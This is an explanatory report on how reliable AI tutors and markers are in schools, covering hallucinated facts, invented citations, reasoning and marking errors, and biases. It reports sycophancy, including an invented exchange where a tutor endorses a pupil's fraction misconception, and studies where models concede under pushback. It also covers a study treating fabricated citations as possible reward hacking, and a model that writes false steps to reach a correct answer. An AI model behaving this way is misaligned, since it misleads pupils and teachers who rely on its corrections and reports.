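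A low rate also does not show that a model knows much. In September, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, on an earlier version of the test. A model can achieve this by declining to answer almost every question it doesn't know the answer to, which may be most of the test.

Scores on the test have risen quickly. When it appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported. A year later the best score was 54, even though the October 2026 revision had removed questions that were too easy for models.

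### From hard facts to school facts

That revision is one reason the test cannot give an error rate for school material. Its makers want questions that separate the best models, so they drop the ones nearly every model gets right, which would include many school facts. Suppose a model knows 99% of the facts in a primary science course and guesses on 59% of the rest, the same rate as GPT-6.2 Astra on AA-Omniscience. It would give about 0.6 false answers per 100 questions, compared with 24 in the earlier example.

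The Eedi trial's error rate of 0.14% comes from real lessons, but the drafts were short messages about one maths question at a time, from a system designed more to ask questions than to state facts. Solving school problems correctly is also a separate matter from recalling facts. A history tutor that explains the causes of the First World War makes many more factual claims per message.

If each claim in a generated lesson has a 0.5% chance of being false, independently of the others, a lesson with 40 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one falsehood. A developer could thus advertise an error rate of 0.5% or 18% for the same material, depending on whether it counts claims or lessons. Kalai and colleagues count any reply with one or more falsehoods as an error, but they note that a measure for longer texts should reflect the number of falsehoods.

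Small trials can miss errors this rare. A teacher who checked 200 claims at that rate would find one false claim on average, and would have a 37% chance of finding none. Evidence is also limited in medical education, where a wrong fact can be dangerous. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* reviewed 21 sources. Only five tested models directly, and their methods and definitions differed too much for the reviewers to combine the results.

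None of these figures comes from generated lesson plans or from a school course in history or science, so a school considering a lesson generator cannot use them to estimate its error rate. The school would do better to ask the seller how many of the generator's claims a subject teacher checked, which model generated them, and how many were wrong.

### Invented references

Invented references are a problem mainly for older pupils, who may ask a chatbot for essay sources. Choi and Smith write that university students commonly report them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory based on facts seen only once in training does not explain invented references well, because most published work appears in many places, including the author's web page and other people's reference lists. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does.

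Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether the later stages of training cause models to invent citations. Twelve versions of openly available models, taken from before and after those stages, answered 900 questions on American case law, medicine and computing-related science. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones, and some had none. A language model with web search judged whether each cited work existed, and a person checked a sample of its verdicts.

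The fabrication rate was 4.8% before the later training and 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the fully trained models but not, on average, in the others, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect. Naboulsi also built a simple program that scored only the surface features of citations, not whether the works existed. It gave the fully trained models' output the higher score 86% of the time, because that output cited more.

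This fits the idea that training rewards answers that look well sourced. However, if rewards were the cause, fabrication should have risen most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it did not. The models may have been following the instruction to cite something. Naboulsi's verdict on the reward explanation is "possibly, but not proven".

The 56.7% figure does not measure the chatbots most pupils use. The models tested had 8 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and were much weaker than the best available. Some questions deliberately had no correct source, and the judge sometimes labelled real works as fake when its searches failed. The rate also depends heavily on the model. In a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, cited by Naboulsi, GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its academic references, compared with 18% for GPT-4.

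Even so, teachers should worry that asking these models for citations produced more false references, because pupils are commonly told to ask for sources. A pupil has to open the source and find the claim in it, since a false reference can have a plausible title, author and year.

### Answering from a textbook

Giving the model the approved text can reduce both kinds of falsehood. In retrieval, software splits a textbook into passages, searches for those closest to the pupil's question, and adds them to the model's input with an instruction to answer from them. The model can then give the mill owner's name even if it did not retain it from training, provided the name is in the book and the software finds the right passage. A teacher can also trace the answer to a page.

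Choi and Smith say that having a model search a collection of documents before it answers reduces factual errors when reliable information is available, but does not stop it from producing a plausible answer when it is unsure. Naboulsi cites hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, published by Magesh and colleagues in 2025, for commercial legal research tools that search a database of cases before they answer. Those tools are now old, and a single textbook is far easier to search than a country's case law, so a school tool should do better. Its search could still miss the right document in the collection.

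Suppose a pupil working from a chapter on fractions asks where the word "fraction" comes from, and the chapter doesn't say. Retrieval won't find the answer, so the model must abstain or fall back on its training, which could produce the Fractus answer again. As Kalai and colleagues point out, right-or-wrong marking rewards a guess whenever a search fails, so a model trained to score well on such tests may guess. The remedy is to teach it to say that the chapter doesn't cover the question, and then to test it on questions that the chapter leaves out.

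In *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education*, medical trainers questioned a model that played a patient from a written script. Two assessors recorded whether each answer was in the script, whether any refusal was appropriate, and whether anything the model made up was medically reasonable. A school could check a model's answers against a textbook in the same way. It would have to decide how to mark additions that are true but not in the book, which a teacher may or may not want.

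Errors can remain even when the search finds the right page. The model may misread a table, drop a "not", or apply a rule wrongly to the pupil's example. Software can check the answer against the passage, but this check cannot catch a mistake in the book itself. If the chapter still includes the discredited taste map of the tongue, a system that follows the chapter will teach that map to every child who asks.

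## Reasoning errors in school subjects and in judging pupils' work

A model can check a textbook to find out who founded the village school, but it has to reason to judge whether a pupil's argument about 16/64 is valid. A maths tutor needs reasoning for three jobs: solving, which means reaching the right answer; explaining, which means reaching it by steps that are all valid; and diagnosing, which means finding where somebody else's work went wrong. A model that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 has solved the problem. If it gets there by crossing out the sixes, it has explained the problem badly, and if it praises a pupil for crossing them out, it has failed to diagnose a mistake.

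Language models are best at solving problems. The leading ones now solve open problems in research mathematics. In a test that Scientific American described earlier in 2026, the best system scored six or seven out of ten on research-level problems. It was a ChatGPT model that could query Claude and Gemini when it got stuck, and newer models have since overtaken it. On more familiar material, GPT-5 correctly answered 96% of a standard set of algebra, probability and trigonometry problems, according to *MATH 500* (2026) by Vals AI, a model-testing company that has since archived the test.

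A pupil who types an ordinary maths problem into a leading model will nearly always get the right answer. Mistakes are more likely when the problem includes a picture, when the conversation runs over many messages, and above all when the model has to judge the pupil's work.

### Problems that come with a picture

Many school problems cannot be understood without a diagram, such as a triangle, a graph or a circuit. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Croteau and Heffernan, 2026) tested models on 376 such middle-school maths items. GPT-5.4 got about 88% right and its successor, GPT-5.5, about 93%. GPT-5.4 failed 31 items on every attempt, while GPT-5.5 failed 17.

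*Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, on multiple-choice questions from two standard tests of basic physics concepts. The model was shown the questions as screenshots and asked each one 100 times.

| Test | Questions used | Right answers | Questions always right | Questions never right |
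|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics (Force Concept Inventory) | 20 of 30 | 1,525 of 2,000 (76.25%) | 11 | 3 |
| Electricity and magnetism (Conceptual Survey) | 26 of 32 | 1,485 of 2,600 (57.12%) | 11 | 2 |

The errors were concentrated in particular questions. In mechanics, the model got three more questions right 98% of the time. On the remaining six it was right 22% of the time, about what guessing among five options would give. On the 15 electricity and magnetism questions that it did not always get right, it scored 26%.

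On some questions, the model kept making the same mistake. It picked the same wrong option in all 100 trials on two of the mechanics questions, and 87 times on one electricity and magnetism question. A pupil who asked one of these questions again would probably have received the same wrong answer. *GTBench* (2026), a test of models on graph theory (the mathematics of networks), also found that when models got a problem wrong, they got it wrong again in all three repeat runs 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the group of problems.

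Deutsch and Oca allowed the model to reply only with a letter, so it could not write out its working. They also gave it no text version of the questions, so their results can't show whether a wrong answer came from misreading the diagram or from faulty physics. They call every wrong answer a hallucination, although these are more likely to be misreadings or reasoning errors. Newer models probably do better, since GPT-5.5 handled most of the maths diagrams, but maths results don't show how well it would handle circuits and forces.

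### What the engineering students made of the answers

Deutsch and Oca also showed 38 engineering students four of GPT-5.1's solutions, two right and two wrong, each with a brief justification. The students had to accept or reject each solution and rate their confidence.

| Solution shown | Students who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| Wrong, mechanics | 36 of 38 (94.7% rejected it) |
| Wrong, electricity and magnetism | 34 of 38 (89.5% rejected it) |
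| Right, mechanics | 34 of 38 (89.5% accepted it) |
| Right, electricity and magnetism | 26 of 38 (68.4% accepted it) |

The paper concludes that engineering students "do not reliably detect" wrong solutions, but these figures fit that conclusion poorly. The students accepted a wrong solution in 6 of 76 judgements and rejected a right one in 16 of 76, which suggests that any problem was too much suspicion. Some of those who accepted a wrong solution were highly confident, but six cases are too few to support a strong conclusion.

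The paper also reports that students who used AI more often scored lower overall, with a correlation of −0.36. This doesn't show that heavy users believe whatever a chatbot tells them, because the overall score counts both kinds of mistake, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of correct solutions. The students were also adults who had studied the subject and whose only task was to judge the solutions, so their results are weak evidence about a ten-year-old doing homework.

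### Keeping every step valid

A model can reach the right answer in a conversation and still teach something false along the way. *Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in college algebra, using five OpenAI models released in 2024 or earlier, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. When the models simply had to solve 110 problems, they got 85.5% right on average.

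Three evaluators then played the part of students and asked each of the five models to tutor them through 30 problems without giving away the answer. Two reviewers read the 150 conversations. The final answer was right in 88.6% of them, and the reviewers rated the teaching as good in 90%, but only 56.6% were entirely free of errors. GPT-4o did best, with 75% of its conversations free of errors.

Some mistakes were contradictions between steps in solutions that still reached the right answer. In four conversations the model reached a wrong conclusion and rejected the student's correct one. In three it marked a correct intermediate step as wrong. Some errors were trivial, such as treating √4 and 2 as different answers, but a pupil told that 2 is wrong may not realise that only the notation differs.

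The reviewers sometimes disagreed about what counted as correct. One passed 22 of o1-preview's 30 conversations and the other passed 15. Across all five models, their totals imply that they disagreed on at least 18 conversations. The 56.6% is therefore an average of two opinions, and a stricter reviewer might have given a lower figure.

It also looks much worse than the Eedi trial's 0.14%, partly because it is measured per conversation instead of per message. If each conversation had ten replies and errors occurred independently, it would correspond to an error in about 5.5% of replies. The rest of the difference could be because Eedi used a newer model, gave it a narrower task, or had tutors count factual errors, which may not include every correct step marked wrong.

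*The Promise and Limits of LLMs in Constructing Proofs and Hints* (2025) found that models in a logic tutor were better at solving problems than at explaining them. DeepSeek-V3 got up to 86.7% of proof steps right, but only 75% of its hints were accurate, and it was weak at explaining why a hint applied. Today's models solve algebra and logic problems more accurately than those tested, so their explanations probably contain fewer errors too, but a seller who quotes only a score for final answers has not shown that they do.

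### Finding the first wrong step

Teachers find marking easier with the worked solution beside them, because they can compare instead of solving the problem again. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested whether a worked solution also helps models mark. They asked models to name the step containing the first mistake in each of 1,002 wrong solutions to primary-level word problems and 2,077 to harder problems.

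Each model looked for the mistake in three versions of the task. In the first, it had only the problem and the wrong solution. In the second, it also had the worked solution. In the third, it used the worked solution to write a corrected copy of the pupil's work, keeping the pupil's method and changing only what was wrong, and then used that copy to look for the mistake. The table gives results for the word problems, where picking a step at random would find the mistake 18% of the time.

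| Model | Pupil's work only | With worked solution | With corrected copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% | 64% | 65% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro (Google's teaching model) | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| Llama 3 70B | 43% | 50% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math (specialised for solving maths) | 45% | 30% | 19% |

Even when it was given the answer, the best model missed the first mistake more than a third of the time. On the harder problems, none of the six models scored much above 51%.

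One of the paper's examples shows why a worked solution helps less than one might expect. The pupil took six steps and used an unknown, x, while the worked solution took three steps without one. The two had no intermediate number in common until the pupil's fourth step, so there was little to compare. A corrected copy of the pupil's work solves this problem because it follows the pupil's own method.

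Qwen's maths model, by contrast, often copied the pupil's mistake into its "corrected" version, then added false steps that led to the right final answer. It could solve the same problems on its own. Across the models, the ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to the ability to find the mistake in someone else's attempt.

All six models date from 2024, as do the four tested in *TutorGym* (2025). None of those four did better than chance at recognising pupils' incorrect steps. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026) reports that GPT-5 located the first error in fewer than 8% of flawed solutions. The paper's numbers are hard to trust, because its answer key numbers the steps from zero and a model that counts from one can be marked wrong even when it finds the error. In one of the paper's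 examples, about tan 315°, GPT-4 described the mistake exactly but got no credit because it called it step 3 where the key has step 2.

If models often counted from one, that alone could explain much of the low score. The paper also reports that GPT-5 solved only 30.5% of the paper's harder problems, whereas Vals AI recorded 96% on problems from the same collection. A gap that large suggests a fault in the scoring.

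A chatbot tutor for law students gave wrong or misleading feedback even though its makers had supplied the answers. In the University of Wollongong's *Researchers created a chatbot to help teach a university law class*, Armin Alimardani and Emma Jane describe SmartTest, a chatbot to which teachers can add questions, model answers and instructions. In 2023 they tested it with GPT-4 in five rounds of a criminal law course, with about 35 students in each round. When students had to apply the law to a short scenario, 40% to 54% of conversations contained at least one piece of wrong or misleading feedback. For simple short-answer questions, the share was 6% to 27%. Sometimes the chatbot confirmed a wrong answer and then gave the right one.

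The researchers later replayed exchanges that GPT-4 had handled badly, using newer models such as GPT-4.5, and found no consistent improvement. They replayed only these failures, so the results cannot give an error rate for the newer models, and GPT-4.5 is now old. The difference between the two kinds of question probably matters more to schools. A scenario can have several defensible lines of argument, so a single model answer covers less of what a student might reasonably write.

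### When a valid method gets marked wrong

Suppose an eleven-year-old works out 8/15 ÷ 2/3 by dividing the tops (8 ÷ 2 = 4) and the bottoms (15 ÷ 3 = 5), which gives 4/5. The class has learned to turn the second fraction upside down and multiply, which also gives 8/15 × 3/2 = 24/30 = 4/5. A model that compares the pupil's work with the taught method finds no upside-down fraction, so it wrongly replies that the pupil was lucky because you can't just divide the tops and the bottoms.

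You can in fact divide fractions by dividing the tops and dividing the bottoms. Dividing 8/15 by 2/3 means finding the number that you multiply by 2/3 to get 8/15. You multiply fractions by multiplying the tops and multiplying the bottoms, so dividing the tops and the bottoms reverses this and gives 4/5, since 4/5 × 2/3 = 8/15. The method works for any two fractions, although it gets messy when the numbers don't divide evenly. For example, 1/2 ÷ 3/5 gives 1/3 over 2/5, which equals 5/6.

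On the page, this looks a lot like crossing out the sixes, because both are untaught shortcuts that give the right answer. To tell them apart, the marker has to work out why the method works or try it on other numbers. A pupil who believes the model will drop a sound method and may start to doubt their correct understanding of multiplying fractions.

*Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* (Yasir, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of mistake in propositional logic, where a student proves a conclusion from given statements using a fixed set of rules. Software can therefore list every valid step from any point in a proof. The researchers took 516 unfinished proofs from a university tutoring system and sorted possible next steps into three kinds: the best step, a valid step that brings the conclusion no closer, and an invalid step. They then had seven models judge the steps and write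 feedback.

The models recognised the best steps almost perfectly. With other steps, their mistakes differed greatly:

| Model | Valid detours marked wrong | Invalid steps accepted as valid |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 6% |
| o3 | 41% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13% | 71% |

A school that compared the models only on invalid steps would choose Llama, which caught nearly all of them by rejecting almost anything unexpected. Gemini accepted unusual methods because it accepted nearly everything. Telling the models which rule the expert had used, as well as the expert's result, made almost no difference. The valid steps that models marked wrong were, if anything, simpler than the ones they accepted, so difficulty does not explain the rejections. The models seem to have checked whether a step resembled the expert's.

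The study provides only limited evidence about classrooms. No real students took part, because the tutoring system had not recorded their reasoning. Each model played the student and then marked its own steps, so it might well approve an invalid step it had produced. The strongest models in the study, GPT-4.1 and o3, date from early 2025.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Crossing out the sixes gives a right answer for the wrong reason. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) studied this type of mistake in 20,964 real answers from pupils on Eedi. Experts had labelled each pupil's written explanation, and about 1.6% of the answers were of this type. In one example, a pupil facing (−8) − (−5) reasons that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that, since there are negatives, the answer must be −3. That is correct, but the same rule gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer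 is 3.

Gemini 3 Flash, a fast, fairly recent model, caught 51 of the 61 such answers in the test set, or 84%. T5, a much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task, caught 57%. Llama 3.1 8B matched Gemini's 84%, but it also found fault with nearly half of the pupils whose reasoning was sound, while Gemini did so for 6%.

When a mistake is rare, even a 6% false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. In 1,000 pupil answers, about 16 would be right for the wrong reason. Gemini would catch about 13 of them and wrongly flag nearly 60 others. Telling all of the roughly 70 flagged pupils that they have misunderstood would mislead most of them, whereas giving each of them one more question would take up only a minute of a wrongly flagged pupil's time.

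Better questions would prevent many of these cases. Two question types accounted for 71% of them, because a common wrong method happened to work for the numbers chosen. If a teacher replaces (−8) − (−5) with (−5) − (−8), or 16/64 with 12/24, the wrong method will give a wrong answer, which even a simple answer-checker will catch.

### Handwritten and drawn work

Most primary pupils show their reasoning by drawing number lines, arrays and crossed-out sums rather than typing it, so a model has to read these drawings before it can judge them. In *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models released in 2025 questions about 2,030 images of American pupils' work, which teachers had already described.

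Every model read correct work more accurately than work with mistakes. After allowing for differences between the maths problems, the gap in describing what was on the page ranged from 6 percentage points for GPT-5 to 10 for Llama 4 Scout. When one of the researchers redrew 336 pieces of work neatly, the models' scores generally rose but the gap remained, so messy handwriting wasn't the main cause.

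A more likely cause is that models fill in what a pupil with the correct answer would have drawn. When one pupil drew 12 squares to show cups of red paint, the model reported nine, the number in the correct solution. In four of the models, 29% to 35% of the false descriptions of flawed work matched what pupils with correct answers had done. This is a serious weakness in a tutor because it hides mistakes from the children who most need help with them.

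The models did worst on questions about whether a pupil's work was correct and what was wrong with it. They improved when they were also given a teacher's written description of the page, but even then they did worse on these questions than they did on other questions without the description. Some models reported mistakes that weren't there, while others missed real ones.

The newest models do well on a different test of marking handwritten maths. On Vals AI's *SAGE* (2026), updated in November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scores highest at 91.3%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 90.5%. Both still get about one judgement in eleven wrong. The scores don't show whether these errors fall mainly on pupils who made mistakes, as they did with the 2025 models. A school would need that breakdown before letting a model mark without a teacher.

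### Naming the cause and tracking what a pupil knows

After finding a mistake, a tutor has to decide what caused it, because an arithmetic slip needs a quick correction while a misunderstanding of fractions may take a whole lesson. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *MisconceptDialogue*, tested five small open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on finding mistakes and identifying the misconceptions behind them. Mistral 7B was the best at telling right answers from wrong ones in a mixed set but the worst at identifying the misconception, choosing correctly from a list of 55 misconceptions at most 26% of the time. Qwen3.5 9B was the best at identifying the misconception, with 55% correct.

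On average, the models judged 56% of answers to be wrong when they saw only the last answer, and 80% when they saw the full conversation. The share of correct answers they recognised fell from 44% to 20%. A test containing only wrong answers would have shown this change as an improvement.

Larger models also tend to favour certain diagnoses. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) compared models' diagnoses with human ones in school maths conversations and found that, when models misjudged the cause, they most often attributed it to a gap in understanding. In one case, a pupil had given two correct division facts before the message broke off mid-step, and the models agreed on a conceptual gap even though there was nothing to diagnose. Agreement among several models is therefore weak evidence that a diagnosis is correct, including in checks that take a majority vote.

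Good tutors also remember what a pupil could do last week. Older tutoring systems estimate this with knowledge tracing, which after every answer updates the probability that the pupil has mastered each skill. *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a small neural network built for this purpose with Llama 3 8B, a language model from 2024. Both predicted whether a pupil would get the next question right, using records from an American maths platform.

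The researchers scored the tracing network and Llama by AUC, the probability that a program gives a higher chance of success to a question the pupil got right than to one the pupil got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The tracing network scored 0.83. Llama scored 0.69, or 0.77 after nearly 200 hours of extra training on the pupils' records. Llama also sometimes lowered its estimate of a skill after a correct answer. Its early predictions were less accurate, so a new pupil would be more likely to get work at the wrong level.

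Llama 3 8B is small and old, and it was given question numbers, skill names and results, but not the wording of the questions or the pupil's working. The comparison therefore cannot show how a leading model of late 2026 would do with a full record of lessons. A company could avoid this problem by running a tracing program and passing its estimates to the chatbot.

A chatbot given a correct diagnosis of a pupil's misconception would still have to use it. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues told the small models which misconception a simulated pupil had, but in some runs deliberately gave them the wrong one. Whether the diagnosis was right or wrong made almost no difference to how often the pupil solved a new problem afterwards.

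## Cognitive biases and sycophancy in tutoring and marking

To test a model for a cognitive bias, researchers give it two prompts that differ only in a feature that should not matter, such as a number or a name, and compare the answers. The same prompt can produce a mark of 13 one time and 15 the next, so researchers run each version many times and compare the averages.

In this invented example, a teacher asks a model to mark a history essay out of 20, sometimes mentioning another essay by the same pupil. Each average comes from fifty runs.

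| Added to the prompt | Average mark |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.0 |
| The pupil has written one earlier essay | 13.8 |
| The earlier essay got 6 out of 20 | 12.1 |
| The earlier essay got 18 out of 20 | 15.3 |

Including an earlier mark of 6 lowers the essay's mark by 1.9. Mentioning another essay without giving its mark lowers it by 0.2, so the number itself accounts for 1.7. An earlier mark of 18 raises the essay's mark by 1.5. This pull towards a number is called anchoring, which would not explain the results if the 6 and the 18 had both lowered the mark. The earlier mark may help to predict how well the pupil writes, but the teacher asked for a mark for this essay, which has not changed.

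### Earlier marks

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, ran a similar test on eight models. The models marked 20 AI-written texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one version, the prompt presented the text as a revision and included an earlier score, which was actually a random number below the pass mark. This lowered the average mark by 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, both models from 2025. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B's marks barely changed.

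The effect of an earlier score on GPT-4.1's marks may not be anchoring in the strict sense. The model gave one piece of creative writing an average of 5.00 when the prompt included no history, 4.80 when the prompt called it a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt also gave an earlier score. An earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9, although anchoring should make the lower score reduce the mark more. The model may instead have treated the text as one that had already failed. On another text, its marks did rise with the earlier score, as anchoring would predict. Testing earlier scores above the pass mark would have helped to distinguish the two explanations, but the researchers did not do this.

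On the one text where the researchers told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores, the drop did not shrink. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop from 0.43 to 0.63. The surest remedy is to leave earlier scores out of the prompt, but this is awkward for products that tailor feedback to a pupil's record.

Marked examples can help a model mark essays, but less than the drop in its average error suggests. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), a panel of models including GPT-5.2 marked 55 physics essays. Showing the models marked examples cut their average error from 13.4 to 3.2, but their ranking of the essays still bore almost no relation to the human ranking. A model can get a small average error by giving every essay a middling mark, so a school also needs to check whether the marks separate strong essays from weak ones.

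### The wording of a question

Suppose Ana reads for 20 minutes on each of three days and Ben reads for 30 minutes on each of two. Both have read for an hour, but a pupil might ask "Did Ben read more?" or "Did Ben read less?" Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, gave six models 300 comparisons of this kind. When a question contained "more", "less" or "equal", the models' wrong answers tended to match that word. In the worst case, a model given questions containing "equal" answered "equal" to 94% of the problems in which the amounts differed. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 generally made fewer such errors than the smaller models, and the effect shrank when models wrote out their reasoning first.

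This is a form of framing, in which the wording of a question changes the answer although the facts stay the same. The classic test describes the same outcome as either a gain or a loss. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) asked models to choose between saving 200 of 600 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. In other runs, they described the certain option as 400 people dying. Across four such scenarios, all six models chose the certain option less often when it was worded as a loss. The drop ranged from 27 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 79 (Llama 4 Maverick).

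GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4 when it could first read four cards with more details, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the cards gave reasons to prefer the option with a certain outcome, so GPT-4.1's improvement may not come from better reasoning.

Those six models answered without first working through the problem. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and 360 people on choices between gambles. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem before answering, made nearly the same choices whatever the wording or the order of the options. Wording affected conversational models such as GPT-4.1 more than it affected people. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning explained much of the difference between the two groups of models.

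Such training may help because gambles have a calculable best answer, which advice often lacks. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), switching between gain and loss wording changed the recommendations of seven models in 32% of matched cases, mostly between an uncertain answer and a definite one. None of these studies tested marking, where the equivalent would be telling a model that a pupil got 14 out of 20 questions right, or 6 out of 20 wrong.

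### True conclusions from bad arguments

Belief bias is people's tendency to accept an invalid argument because they believe its conclusion. For example, a pupil might write that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the premises, since mice also need water and are not flowers. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites several studies that found this bias in language models too. A model that marked work with this bias would reward pupils for reaching a true conclusion by bad reasoning.

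Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, asked 14 models whether the conclusions of 160 short arguments followed from their premises. On average, the models scored 10.8 percentage points higher when a conclusion's believability matched its validity than when the two conflicted. The gap was under 2 points for the four most accurate models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 47 points for the small Llama 3.2 3B.

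The largest gaps may be mostly an artefact of the test. Half of the arguments used made-up words ("all blargs are zimons"), and the researchers counted these as unbelievable. Their published counts imply that 64 of the 82 arguments in the "same way" group were invalid, but only 20 of the 78 in the "conflict" group. A program that rejected every argument without reading it would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, which would look like a belief bias of 52 points.

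Llama 3.2 3B behaved much like that program, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments. Gemma 3 27B accepted far too many and appeared to have the opposite bias. The result for the best models is more reliable, because they got nearly everything right in both groups. A fairer test would include equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments in each group.

### Order, length and style

When a model compares two essays, researchers can test for an effect of order by swapping them. If the model prefers whichever essay comes first both times, its preference depends on order rather than quality. Researchers can test for an effect of length by padding an answer with repetition. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) notes that earlier studies found both effects in models used as judges, but that most of this evidence comes from judging machine-written text rather than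 students' work. A school that uses a model to compare essays can run each pair in both orders and send any contradictory results to a teacher.

Style is more complicated because it should sometimes affect the mark. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), changes in writing style affected two models' marks a great deal for essays, slightly for maths and hardly at all for programming. A pupil shouldn't lose marks for informal wording if the algebra is correct, but an English teacher may be marking style, so part of the effect on essays could be legitimate.

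One way to judge a model's strictness is to compare its marks with human marks. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that models were consistently stricter than human raters on grammar and conventions. A school can adjust the marks to correct for a consistent gap if it has enough human-marked essays to measure it.

### How approval can train a model to agree

A model may also agree with a pupil's wrong suggestion. A likely cause of this sycophancy is training on human approval, in which people see pairs of replies and pick the one they prefer. Developers often train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model to produce replies that the second model scores highly.

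Raters might compare 100 pairs of replies in which one kindly corrects a pupil's mistake and the other kindly agrees with it. If they prefer agreement in 55 pairs, perhaps because some raters haven't noticed the mistake, agreement earns a slightly higher score. Training maximises the score rather than reproducing the 55–45 split, so the model may learn to agree far more than 55% of the time. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o overly agreeable, an episode cited in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026). Researchers still disagree about the exact mechanism.

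*Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) tested five OpenAI models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a student's suggested answer. Mentioning a wrong answer lowered the accuracy of the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, by up to 15 percentage points, while mentioning the right one raised it by almost as much. The model was therefore most accurate for students who already had the right answer.

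The larger models changed their answers less often, but the newer ones were not always better. GPT-4.1 switched to a suggested answer on 6.2% of questions, compared with 4.4% for the older GPT-4o. The models could reply only with a letter, and Arvin did not test unattributed suggestions. Some of the effect may therefore come from a tendency to choose any answer that appears in the prompt, similar to anchoring, rather than from deference to the student.

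### When a pupil argues back

In an invented exchange, a pupil tells a tutor that 1/8 is bigger than 1/4 because 8 is bigger than 4. The tutor replies, "Think of a pizza. If you cut it into eight slices, each one is smaller than if you cut it into four." The pupil writes, "But my notes say the bigger number wins. Please don't tell me I'm wrong again." The tutor answers, "Sorry, I didn't mean to upset you! You're right that 8 is bigger than 4, so if that's the rule in your notes, stick with it for your class."

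The apology is kind, and 8 is bigger than 4, but the pupil now thinks that both the notes and the tutor support the mistake. A better tutor could be just as kind but explain that the rule probably refers to fractions with the same bottom number, such as 5/8 and 3/8, and then go back to the pizza.

Kasneci and Kasneci tested how often this happens, using 252 misconceptions from six subjects, including maths, biology and economics. A scripted student stated a misconception, the model replied, and the student pushed back in one of three ways. The table shows how often the model conceded in its next reply.

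| How the student pushed back | Example | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citing authority | "My notes say" the misconception | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Seeking reassurance | Begging the tutor not to say they are wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Using misleading terminology | Citing complex analysis to defend x = 3 as the only solution of x² = 9 | 7.7% | 17.9% |

The models gave in in 14.1% of 4,529 replies. Their totals were almost identical, so a single score would have hidden their different weaknesses. GPT-5.2 usually resisted the irrelevant terminology but gave in more than twice as often when a student wanted comfort. Better reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee that a tutor will stick to a correction. The student's apparent confidence made little difference to GPT-5.2, but Claude gave in to terminology more often when the student had begun hesitantly (27%) than when they had sounded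 sure (14%).

The true rate may be higher. GPT-5.2 and Claude also served as judges, and GPT-5.2 passed all of its own replies, including 322 that were ultimately labelled as giving way. Kasneci and Kasneci themselves settled all 530 disagreements between the judges. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed, and overturned 10. If the judges were wrong about the same share of the other replies they both passed, the overall rate would be about 23%, although a sample of 98 gives only a rough estimate.

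Some of the labels are debatable. In one dialogue, according to the student's notes, a minimum wage has no effect on employment, and GPT-5.2 replies that this is the right answer for that course. The study counts this as giving way, but economists disagree about the effect, and a tutor has some reason to follow a course's conventions. Kasneci and Kasneci accept that tact and deference can be appropriate, but say they count only replies that endorse or substantially blur a misconception.

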